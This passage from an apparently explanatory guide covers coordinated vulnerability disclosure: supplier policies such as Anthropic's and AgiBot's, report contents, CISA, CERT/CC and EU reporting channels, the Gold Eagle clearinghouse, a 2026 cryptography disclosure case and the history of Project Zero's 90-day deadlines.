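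CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes may not reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently. Embargoes with many participants are also more likely to leak, since anyone who knows about the flaw can reveal it, even by accident. A widely used AI library is more exposed to this risk because many downstream suppliers need to know about the flaw early to prepare. The agencies give no measurements of either risk. Their flexible approach suits products as different as a website and a robot, but it also lets a slow supplier choose a very long embargo.

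### Fixing, publishing and reviewing

The supplier should let the finder check a fix before releasing it, because the fix may block the finder's example but leave another way to exploit the same mistake. Developers should also look for similar mistakes elsewhere in their products, and tell senior management if one type keeps appearing. The supplier should release the fix outside its normal schedule if the time frame in the policy requires it.

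The supplier then publishes an advisory that anyone can read without logging in or paying. It should include the affected versions, the remedy, the CVE identifier, the cause, the severity and whether attacks are under way. The agencies also recommend publishing it in a machine-readable format so that customers' software can pick it up automatically. A silent fix, typically one whose release notes do not mention the flaw, leaves customers without any of this information.

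The agencies also warn against blanket non-disclosure agreements, which can stop a finder from warning users even if the supplier never releases a patch. To outsiders, such a supplier may appear to have few vulnerabilities. Bug bounties can carry the same restriction, so the agencies advise suppliers to check the terms of any outside bounty program or coordinator they use.

Finally, the supplier should review the process regularly. The agencies suggest practice exercises, feedback from researchers, and records of response times and of the number and quality of reports. If many reports lack the same detail, the policy may be unclear about the need for it. The supplier can also use the review to consider whether public credit or a bug bounty would attract more reports.

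### Two policies against the guide

Anthropic now takes vulnerability reports through its bug bounty and has closed its separate disclosure program. The table compares the bounty rules of 7 May 2026 with AgiBot's policy of 4 September 2026.

| Guide's advice | Anthropic | AgiBot |
|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | Infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks | Robots, their AI models, apps and cloud services |
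| Anonymous reports | Not mentioned | Accepted |
| Reply in two to three business days, for example | Three business days | Aims for five business days |
| A stated time frame for repair | None; "promptly" | Aims for a fix, mitigation or update within 90 days |
| Finder checks the fix | Not mentioned | May invite the finder |
| No blanket limits on disclosure | Finder waits for written confirmation | Finder gives a reasonable time; timing by agreement |
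| Public advisory | Not promised | Promised when a fix is released |
| Research counts as authorised | Promises only not to take legal action | Yes |
| Help if a third party sues | Not promised | Not promised |

Anthropic replies faster, but AgiBot follows more of the guide. The biggest gap in Anthropic's rules is that finders must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about a flaw, and the company has no deadline for giving it. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies. Still, a finder who follows the rules could wait indefinitely, whereas Anthropic gives other suppliers 90 days when it finds flaws in their software.

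Anthropic's safe harbour is also weaker. The company decides in its "sole determination" whether a finder acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against. Anthropic promises not to sue but does not call the research authorised, so the finder has less to show a prosecutor. However, the policy in force when a finder disclosed a flaw continues to apply to that flaw, which protects the finder from later changes.

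AgiBot's policy contains two inconsistent versions of the section on publication. In one, the company and the finder will agree on any public disclosure, while in the other they will coordinate "where feasible". The policy also excludes flaws that AgiBot has already found internally. Outsiders cannot know which flaws these are, and the company could use the rule to reject a report about a flaw it has left unfixed. AgiBot takes telephone reports through customer service, contrary to the guide's advice, though the telephone option helps people who cannot use a written channel.

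Other robot makers set different terms. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* treats submitting a report as agreement to a list of limits, including not disrupting any of the company's products that the finder does not own. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 90-day target for patches, counted from when the company first confirms the flaw. AgiBot does not say when its 90 days begin. A finder therefore needs to ask when the period starts as well as how long it lasts.

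## Sending the report: suppliers, coordinators and US federal channels

A finder who has decided that a flaw is a vulnerability has to describe it well enough for somebody to fix it, then send the description to the right people, usually the supplier. The US government also runs several reporting channels, which are easy to confuse because one agency, CISA, is involved in most of them. CISA coordinates the disclosure of flaws in commercial products, helps other agencies collect reports about their own websites, and writes the rules on reporting attacks.

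### What a usable report contains

When CERT/CC passes a flaw on to a supplier, it asks whether the vulnerability is real, whether a recent or upcoming release already deals with it, when a fix might be ready if not, and whether the supplier needs more information. A good report lets the supplier answer the first two questions quickly and gives it little reason to ask for more information. The table uses the earlier example of a library that runs code hidden in a model file.

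| Part of the report | What the finder might write |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The library's name, the version tested, where it came from, and whether the newest version has the same flaw |
| Settings | Default settings on an ordinary Linux computer |
| Type of flaw and effect | Opening a crafted model file runs a program with the user's permissions |
| What the attacker needs | A way to get someone to open the file, but no account or password |
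| Demonstration | The smallest harmless file that shows the effect, with instructions for the supplier's staff |
| Who else knows | Other suppliers or coordinators already told, and any sign of attacks |
| Finder's plans | Contact details, disclosure deadline if there is one, and how to give credit |

Testing the newest version before sending a report saves time, because the flaw may already be patched. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The maintainers may have found the problem themselves, or someone else may have reported it first.

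Reports of flaws that depend on a model's behaviour need more detail, because the same input can produce different results between runs. The finder should give the model's name, the date and time, the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. The date matters most for a hosted model, which the supplier may change without a visible version number. The whole conversation is more useful than the single message that triggered the fault, since earlier messages may have contributed to it.

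Describing what an attacker gains is better than arguing for a high severity score. According to Garrity, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than outside human assessors did. Anyone who used an AI tool should therefore tell the supplier whether a person has reproduced the result. By June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers. It had validated 467 and sent the other 1,129 unvalidated, at the maintainers' request. A volunteer maintainer who has not asked for unvalidated reports may reasonably ignore them.

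The report should go through a private channel. Many open-source projects have a public page for ordinary bugs, and a finder who posts there discloses the flaw to everyone. If the only contact is a general mailbox, the finder can first ask for a secure channel without describing the flaw.

### Choosing where to send it

A finder can follow this path:

1. Look for the supplier's disclosure policy or security.txt file and report the flaw there. If the flaw is in shared code, report it to the upstream maintainers.
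2. If nobody replies within the time the policy promises, or within about a week if it promises none, try another contact and keep a record of the dates.
3. If the supplier stays silent, or the finder cannot work out who it is, take the report to a coordinator.
4. Go to a coordinator from the start if the flaw affects many suppliers, or if a supplier has a record of threatening researchers. In the second case, ask the coordinator to withhold the finder's name and get legal advice.
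5. If attackers are already using the flaw, tell the supplier and a coordinator at the same time.
6. If the flaw is in a government agency's own website or network, report it to that agency.

Some suppliers will refer the finder to a coordinator. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) notes that a supplier may use CISA instead of an in-house program or alongside one.

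A coordinator cannot force anyone to write a patch, and it can decline a case. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and lack of staff time as reasons for declining otherwise valid reports. If the supplier and finder disagree about whether a vulnerability exists, CERT/CC may be able to test the product.

A finder may also stop waiting for a silent supplier and publish alone. CERT/CC considers this acceptable and says it is common, particularly when the supplier has confirmed the flaw but never set a patch date. It recommends first sending the supplier a draft of the advisory, which gives the supplier a last chance to correct mistakes. A written publication date sometimes gets a reply when earlier messages did not.

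### How CISA handles a case

CISA's legal authority covers vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. CISA lists open-source software and artificial intelligence by name, along with industrial, medical, connected and ordinary computing products. A flaw in a recipe chatbot is technically eligible, but a flaw in a chatbot that advises nurses is much more likely to get attention.

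Since 17 September 2026, finders have reported vulnerabilities through VINCE-NT (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment – New Technology). CISA hosts it on the "vulnerabilities" subdomain of its website and takes general questions by phone at 1-844-Say-CISA. French (2026) reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that the system calls the finder a "reporter" and the product a "component".

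A case goes through five steps:

1. Collection: CISA takes in direct reports, watches public sources and does some analysis of its own. It makes an initial check that the flaw exists, compares it with earlier reports to find duplicates, and catalogues it.
2. Analysis: CISA and the supplier examine the technical problem and the risk it creates.
3. Mitigation coordination: CISA works with the supplier on a patch or another remedy.
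4. Application of mitigations: Where necessary, CISA allows time for users to obtain, test and install the remedy before the public learns of the flaw.
5. Disclosure: CISA publishes an advisory and a CVE record.

The fourth step matters most for equipment that its owners cannot restart whenever they like. A hospital may have to test an update on a spare infusion pump before installing it on the ones in use. Private notice works best when the supplier knows its customers, as makers of medical and industrial equipment often do, and is hardly possible for a free AI library that anyone can download.

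Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides, describes how a case becomes a CISA advisory. The analyst asks the finder to check the patch where possible. If the supplier or finder is uncooperative, a testing laboratory can check a patch or a proposed workaround instead. Both the supplier and the finder review the advisory before publication.

CISA gives the finder's name and contact details to the supplier unless she asks it not to. It tells her about significant changes in the case but does not share what the supplier told it in confidence. Under the instructions for the earlier version of the platform, a finder could stay anonymous by registering with an email address and username that did not identify her, but CISA warned that anonymity would limit her part in the discussion.

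CISA has no fixed timetable for most cases. It considers the danger to infrastructure or public health, whether the flaw is already public, whether attackers are using it, and how long the supplier needs to prepare a remedy. But if the supplier does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if there is no patch.

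CISA may publish at this point, but it can choose to wait longer. Its policy is unclear on whether a finder's earlier attempt to reach the supplier counts as the first contact, so she should include the dates of her attempts in the report and ask CISA. A finder who has already promised the supplier 90 days should mention that too, because CISA could otherwise publish before the 90 days are up.

It is too early to know whether the new platform has sped up case handling. CISA promises easier forms, better sorting of reports and more automation in publishing advisories. French asked the agency to explain the automation and security improvements but had received no reply when her article appeared.

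### CERT/CC and the two VINCE systems

CERT/CC created the original VINCE in 2020 with CISA funding. Both organisations used it for six years, and a report could involve either. CISA's disclosure team now owns and manages VINCE-NT, and reports to CISA should go there (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). CISA planned to move its active cases to VINCE-NT within weeks and leave inactive ones on the old system.

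Two months after the change, CERT/CC's website still linked to its own reporting form and to the original VINCE. News coverage described VINCE-NT as a replacement, which could give the impression that CERT/CC had stopped taking reports. Instructions written before September 2026 often send finders to VINCE for both CERT/CC and CISA, which is now wrong for CISA.

| | CISA | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
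| What it is | US government agency | Group at Carnegie Mellon University, with CISA as a sponsor |
| Where to report | VINCE-NT | Its own reporting form or the original VINCE |
| Usual time to publication | Varies; as early as 45 days if the supplier is unresponsive or sets no reasonable timetable | 45 days after the first attempt at contact, with room to negotiate |
| What it publishes | Advisory and CVE record | Vulnerability Note |

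CERT/CC, which used the 45-day deadline first, normally aims to publish after 45 days even when the supplier is cooperating, but it may publish sooner if there is significant evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. CISA applies the 45-day deadline only when the supplier is not cooperating.

A finder can report to CERT/CC without an account. If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the supplier and usually shares a draft note with both parties one to two weeks before publication. If the supplier never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream suppliers and sends a last reminder before publishing. Suppliers can add their own statement, for example to dispute the flaw, and CERT/CC publishes it word for word next to the flaw's description.

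By submitting a report, the finder agrees that CERT/CC makes the final decision on what it publishes and when. She still owns the information and can publish it herself at any time. Telling CERT/CC first would be courteous, since other suppliers may be relying on the agreed date.

CERT/CC is most useful when many products share a fault. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 2026) described a mismatch in how Apple's file system and several applications compare file names. Someone with access to the computer could use it to overwrite files that an application was supposed to protect. Archive tools, packaging systems and other software had the same fault, and several suppliers issued patches. A finder working alone would have had to track down each supplier and persuade them all to keep quiet until the others were ready.

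Suppliers can also ask for this help. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source library it uses can have CERT/CC alert the other companies that use it, without revealing who reported the flaw. CERT/CC can also assign a CVE identifier, for example when none of the affected suppliers can, as CERT/CC's *For Reporters* explains.

### Flaws in the government's own systems

VINCE-NT is for flaws in products. If a finder discovers that a federal agency has left a database open to the internet, the fault is in the agency's system and no supplier needs to patch anything, so she should report it under the agency's own vulnerability disclosure policy.

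CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which took effect in September 2020, requires civilian agencies to have vulnerability disclosure policies. It gave them 180 days to publish a policy with a safe harbour for good-faith finders, and two years to bring all their internet-accessible systems into scope. CISA runs the VDP Platform, a shared service for receiving reports under these policies. It is separate from VINCE-NT but has a similar purpose.

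NIST, the federal standards agency, has published broader guidance covering all software, hardware and digital services under federal control. *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-216; Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023) recommends that agencies set up disclosure offices as close as possible to the systems those offices look after. Each flaw should be the responsibility of one office, so that two departments sharing a system cannot each leave it to the other. A Federal Coordination Body, made up of cooperating groups from different parts of government, would track reports and oversee advisories. The NIST document is only guidance, while the CISA directive is compulsory for the agencies it covers.

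CISA's directive and platform do not cover the military. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has run its own disclosure program since 2016, and its Cyber Crime Center receives the reports. In 2021 the department extended the program to all its publicly accessible systems. Permission to test those systems does not include a contractor's private network.

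Some flaws need to be reported to both the agency using the software and the supplier. Suppose an agency's public chatbot reveals other people's benefit claims. The agency can fix this alone if it gave the chatbot access to the wrong files. But if the chatbot software ignores access limits wherever it runs, the supplier also needs to know, because its other customers have the same problem. An outside finder often can't tell which is the cause. She can report the flaw to the agency, explain that she is unsure of the cause, and ask who will contact the supplier.

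### What US law requires of suppliers

Reporting a flaw to CISA is voluntary for finders and generally for suppliers. Some suppliers and operators have legal reporting duties, but these depend on the industry and often concern attacks or safety defects instead of vulnerabilities.

| Who has the duty | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet | A plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure, when applying to sell a new device | In force since March 2023 |
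| Vehicle makers | Notice to the safety regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists | In force; separate cybersecurity guidance is voluntary |
| Sellers of connected devices to federal agencies | A device that does not prevent the agency from following NIST's security and disclosure guidelines, unless the agency grants a waiver | In force since December 2022 |
| Defence contractors whose contracts include the standard clause | A report within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident | In force |
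| Operators of critical infrastructure, under the 2022 incident-reporting law known as CIRCIA | A report within 72 hours of a substantial cyber incident and within 24 hours of paying a ransom | Depends on a final CISA rule, planned for September 2026 |

The vehicle rule is an example of an older law that can cover security flaws. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. No law required the company to report vulnerabilities as such, but a vulnerability that lets a stranger disable the brakes is also a safety defect.

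Federal contractors' duties are less definite. In 2020, Congress ordered NIST to write disclosure guidelines covering companies that provide information systems to agencies, and their subcontractors at every level. Schaffer and colleagues wrote their recommendations in response. A guideline binds a company only if its contract or another rule requires the company to follow it, so two contractors selling similar robots to different agencies may have different duties.

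CIRCIA covers incidents, so if criminals enter a power company's network through a flaw in its AI monitoring software, the power company would have to report the break-in. The law does not require the software's supplier to report the flaw, and an unexploited flaw would not count as an incident. According to news that French links to, CISA was due to finish the rule in September 2026. The 72-hour and 24-hour limits have no force until the rule takes effect, so operators need to check its effective date.

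### The European Union's reporting clocks

The European Union has gone further with the Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. The requirement applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based, including products on the market before the rules began.

| Report | Deadline |
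|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of active exploitation |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. All these reports go through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

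If an American company that sells warehouse robots in Germany learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are exploiting its software, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a patch three weeks later, it must send the final report within two weeks of the release.

These deadlines don't set how soon a manufacturer must publish or patch, and they don't apply to every report from a researcher. Active exploitation means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on someone's system without permission, so a finder's test on her own robot doesn't trigger the deadlines. But if she has seen signs of a real attack, she should say so near the top of her report, because the supplier may have only a day to act on it.

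CISA's 45-day rule applies when a supplier does not cooperate, and it ends in publication. The European rule applies whether or not a manufacturer cooperates, and the information goes to officials, who need not publish it. A company that sells in both markets can therefore have to report to European authorities within a day while negotiating a disclosure date months away with a coordinator in the United States.

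### The June 2026 executive order and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its main provision on vulnerabilities gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The order does not require finders or suppliers to report vulnerabilities, and it sets no disclosure deadline.

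The clearinghouse's jobs under the order are to stop different groups from needlessly scanning the same software, to find and confirm flaws, and to get patches to the systems that most need them. In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities.

An individual finder can mostly ignore Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA's guidance was that Gold Eagle handles AI-assisted reports at large scale and that ordinary disclosure should continue through VINCE, CISA's platform at the time. Gold Eagle also used VINCE to notify suppliers of flaws. Gold Eagle does not replace the channels for reporting an attack in progress.

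Companies with thousands of flaws to report have more reason to consider GOLD EAGLE, but also more questions to settle first. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how companies could join or what confidentiality would apply to the flaws they submitted. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies to consider contractual protections if the law lapsed or did not clearly cover what they were sharing.

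Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought the program could help organisations decide what to patch first. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* says the program's success depends on whether companies trust it with the vulnerabilities they find. Clear confidentiality rules would do more to build that trust than faster software.

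Two other provisions of the order matter to finders. The first creates a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, so that officials can learn what the models can do in cyberattacks. Under the second, the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That provision has no exception for good-faith research, so finders who use AI tools have even more reason to get clear permission from the supplier.

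### Telling the government first: the December 2026 cryptography case

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

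Ordinary coordinated disclosure does not fit this case well because no single supplier maintains the mathematics and nobody can patch it. Every bank, browser and government network that uses the old methods has to switch separately to the post-quantum standards that NIST has already published, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

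The government issued two public notices about the encryption flaws on 2 December, three days before the companies spoke. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets, and that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

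There is a good case for telling the government early here, because it writes many of the standards, runs networks that will take a long time to convert and can warn infrastructure operators privately. Publishing the methods immediately would have helped attackers while almost everyone was still exposed. The companies also argue that laboratories elsewhere could make similar discoveries, so defenders should use the time they have. Their argument is more plausible because two companies found weaknesses separately, although the statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones.

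The main objection is that a government has uses for a vulnerability besides fixing it. The NSA protects American networks, but it also collects intelligence, and a weakness in widely used encryption could help it read other countries' messages. People outside the United States depend on the same cryptography and had no part in deciding when to announce the problem. A government's secrets can also leak. In 2017 a Windows exploit that the NSA had kept secret for years became public, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and companies around the world.

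The United States handles this conflict of interest through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When a federal agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, officials from security, intelligence, law-enforcement and economic departments consider whether to tell the supplier or keep it secret for the government's own use. They weigh how many people rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it would be for intelligence. The White House's 2017 charter for the process favours disclosure in most cases and calls for a yearly review of any flaw the government keeps secret. The deliberations are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily check how often officials put intelligence interests first.

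Flaws that finders report through CISA's coordinated disclosure program are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). CISA cites section 5.4 of the VEP charter for this exemption. Without it, reporting a flaw in a hospital robot to CISA could start a debate among the VEP's members about whether to leave the flaw unfixed. The exemption does not guarantee that nobody elsewhere in government will see the information.

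Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the agency they told, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption covered their reports. The companies have also withheld the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before the public did. The companies could publish at least the month of each report without helping attackers, and the government could say whether it has used the VEP. Until then, outsiders have only the decision-makers' word that early notice served defenders.

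Other governments use the law to learn of flaws early. The EU requires suppliers to report a flaw only once attackers are exploiting it, when it is no longer secret. Since September 2021, China has required suppliers to report a flaw to its industry ministry within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Chinese officials therefore receive a steady supply of information about unpatched flaws, and face the same conflict between defence and intelligence as officials in the United States.

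The argument from the cryptography case is much weaker for an ordinary product flaw. The supplier can write a patch and the government usually can't, so telling officials first delays the repair and means more people know about the flaw. A finder who also wants government help can report to the supplier and to CISA through VINCE-NT on the same day, which keeps the exemption without making the supplier wait.

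## Choosing a deadline: where 90 days came from and what it trades off

Finders arrived at the 90-day disclosure deadline after about 15 years of argument with suppliers, not by calculation. Google (2015) described the figure as "middle-of-the-road" when it extended the deadline from one team to the whole company. Researchers have separately tried to determine how long a deadline should be, using economic models, records of how fast suppliers patch, and estimates of how often two people find the same flaw.

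### From five days to 90

An early written deadline came from a researcher using the pseudonym rain forest puppy. Suppliers had been complaining that they "were never given a chance" to repair flaws, or citing an unwritten rule about how much notice they were due. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, posted to a security mailing list in June, rain forest puppy (2000) said a written rule would now apply to all the researcher's own reports. The first version gave a supplier two days to make contact, then set a five-day wait before publication.

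More than 400 suggestions followed, and by October rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) had replaced both periods with a single period of five working days. The supplier had to reply within that time but did not have to fix anything. If it replied and then sent updates at least every five working days, it could expect as much time as the repair needed, "within fair reason". A supplier that wrote regularly could therefore still take a very long time.

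CERT/CC limited the total time instead. It announced to the same mailing list that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). The rule still stands, and CERT/CC says it has not shortened the period because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet and a shorter deadline would not realistically help. It may publish later if a repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

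Google's interest in deadlines grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google employee, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it. Critics accused him of giving Microsoft only five days to write a patch. He replied that he had spent those days trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days, according to iTnews' *Google: Plug critical holes within 60 days*. A month later Ormandy co-wrote Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), which proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Google's researchers would set each deadline by how hard the flaw was to fix, so a design error would get more time than a simple memory error.

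That September Google clarified that the 60 days were its estimate of how long a critical flaw could stay private before users were better off knowing, so that they could switch off a service or restrict access to it. It wrote that the deadline was not a punishment for slow suppliers and that some flaws would take longer to fix. The right deadline can differ depending on its purpose. One meant to hurry a supplier should be about as long as a competent repair takes, while one meant to warn users should depend on whether attackers are likely to know about the flaw already and whether users can do anything without a patch.

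In July 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a full-time team that looks for flaws in Google's own software and other companies'. In *Announcing Project Zero*, Evans (2014) promised to work with suppliers to get fixes out "in a reasonable time" but gave no number of days. In practice the team used 90 days for every report, and the first well-known clash came that winter.

Project Zero reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on 30 September 2014, and its system published the details automatically on 29 December, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft scolds Google for lack of flexibility in vulnerability disclosure*. Project Zero published details of another Windows flaw on 11 January 2015, two days before Microsoft's scheduled monthly update, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, who ran the company's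 security response team, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might be the ones to suffer.

Google kept the 90-day deadline but relaxed it in February 2015. A supplier could now have up to 14 more days if, before the deadline expired, it set a release date for the fix within those 14 days. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday moved to the next working day, and any flaw still unpatched at its deadline would already have a CVE identifier. The grace period would have covered Microsoft's January case but not the December one, which Microsoft fixed on 13 January, 15 days after the deadline.

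Other finders' deadlines vary. Google's 2015 post listed Yahoo at 90 days and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to suppliers, at 120. The security company Rapid7 has generally aimed to publish about 60 days after first contacting the supplier. ZDI's owner also sells network filters that can block attacks on a flaw before a patch exists, so a long embargo puts its customers at less risk than everyone else. This may be part of the reason for ZDI's longer period.

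### What a fixed date does to a supplier

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let suppliers decide when to disclose flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025). Even a careful supplier may delay, because an undisclosed flaw does it almost no harm from day to day while users bear the risk, and writing and testing a patch takes staff away from products that earn money.

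A deadline gives a supplier a reason to act quickly, because if it passes, customers will learn that the supplier knew about the flaw for three months and did not fix it. The supplier's security team can also use a date it cannot move to argue for extra staff, which is more persuasive than a general warning. Project Zero says one supplier's response time fell by 40% over seven years of reports about the same product, and another supplier doubled how often it released security updates. It does not name either company, and both could have had other reasons to improve.

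If the supplier says it will not issue a patch, Project Zero stops treating the flaw as a vulnerability and opens the report for public discussion, with its own assessment of the supplier's answer. This does the supplier no harm if it is right about the flaw, but if it dismissed a real vulnerability to avoid work, the details become public while the flaw is still unpatched.

All of this depends on the supplier believing that the deadline will be enforced. If extensions are available on request, the easiest response to a difficult report is to request one, and every supplier has a plausible reason. Extensions are also unfair to competitors that paid for overtime to finish on time. They are a particular problem for Google because it reports flaws in its rivals' products as well as its own. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, said that the team wanted to apply its deadlines "without fear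 or favour", and that it had made only two exceptions in five years.

By July 2025 Project Zero had extended 10 of its 2,103 deadlines. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws, which it published after 216 days. Four more were for flaws that let an attacker run code on a phone's modem over the internet, which it published after 136 to 174 days. Another four were for flaws that attackers were already using, which normally have a seven-day limit. Project Zero published three of those after about 100 days. A finder who follows the same policy should expect a few cases in which keeping to the date would be reckless, but they should be rare enough that no supplier plans on getting an extension.

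The grace period is also an extension, but its conditions are public and the same for everyone. It lasts at most 14 days and is available only to a supplier that has committed to a release within that time. These fixed conditions keep suppliers from bargaining, although they may also encourage some to plan for day 104 instead of day 90.

Microsoft objected that any fixed period ignores real differences between flaws. Updating an online service is simpler than repairing a hardware device or an old platform on which thousands of companies have built applications. The argument is strongest for products such as robots, which also need testing for physical safety. But it does not settle who should judge how much time a repair needs. Microsoft wanted the finder to work with the supplier until a fix was available, but Google had set deadlines because of its earlier experience with that arrangement.

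### Does publishing an unfixed flaw hurt users?

Sometimes the supplier misses the deadline, and the finder then has to publish or lose credibility. Project Zero argues that publishing has little short-term effect on attackers. It usually publishes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and turning its report into a reliable attack takes considerable work. Anyone able to do that work could usually find other flaws, and a patch tends to arrive soon after the missed deadline.

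Microsoft disagreed in 2015. It repeated its earlier warning that publication makes attacks more likely, and added that attackers used almost none of the privately reported flaws before suppliers fixed them. It again gave no figures, and any records are unlikely to include secret attacks on undisclosed flaws.

A later analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute looked at 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that the analysis found releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem any sooner. This is a good reason to leave an exploit out of a report published at the deadline. It is weaker evidence on whether to publish the report, because a finder can publish a flaw without working attack code and the study included no flaws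 that attackers ignored.

The disagreement is about how much effort it takes to turn a published description into a working attack. Project Zero's argument is good while that effort is large, but gets weaker as tools reduce it. The argument also applies less well to flaws that attackers can exploit without combining them with others. For example, a robot that accepts commands from anyone on its network is dangerous as soon as people know about the flaw.

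### Time to install the fix: 2020 to 2025

Users are protected only once they install a patch, and Project Zero's original policy allowed no time for that. Until the end of 2019, it published a flaw's details when the supplier released a fix, or at 90 days if that came sooner. Suppliers complained that most users were still exposed at that point. They also found the timing unpredictable, because individual researchers decided when a flaw counted as fixed.

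In January 2020 Project Zero began a trial in which it published the details of a flaw on day 90, even if the supplier fixed it sooner. If a supplier released a patch on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install it before the details became public. Project Zero also hoped for more thorough repairs, since suppliers had too often blocked one example of a flaw without fixing its cause. If a fix was incomplete, the team added the new details to the existing report and did not give the supplier a new deadline.

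The reward for early patches did not noticeably change how suppliers scheduled their work, according to Willis (2021). From 2021 Project Zero allowed 90 days to write the patch and a separate patch-adoption period of 30 days before it published technical details, a policy known as "90+30". The table shows when Project Zero would publish the details of the same flaw under each version of its policy.

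| When the supplier releases the fix | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | About day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 80 | About day 80 | Day 90 | Day 110 |
| Day 100, in an agreed grace period | Some time after day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| No fix and no grace period | From day 90, at the researcher's discretion | Day 90 | Day 90 |

The grace period uses up part of the patch-adoption period, so the latest normal disclosure date is day 120. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days, with a three-day grace period. Users still get 30 days to install a fix once one exists.

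Willis accepted that delaying the publication of details under 90+30 would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test whether a patch works and write rules to detect attacks. Meanwhile, attackers can still work out the flaw from the patch. Project Zero agreed to the delay partly to end an argument about releasing details that was interfering with its other work with suppliers.

Willis also presented 90+30 as a starting point that most suppliers could meet, and expected to shorten it gradually. He suggested 84+28 for 2022, because a period divisible by seven is less likely to end on a weekend. But Project Zero was still using 90+30 in mid-2025.

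### Reporting Transparency and the upstream patch gap

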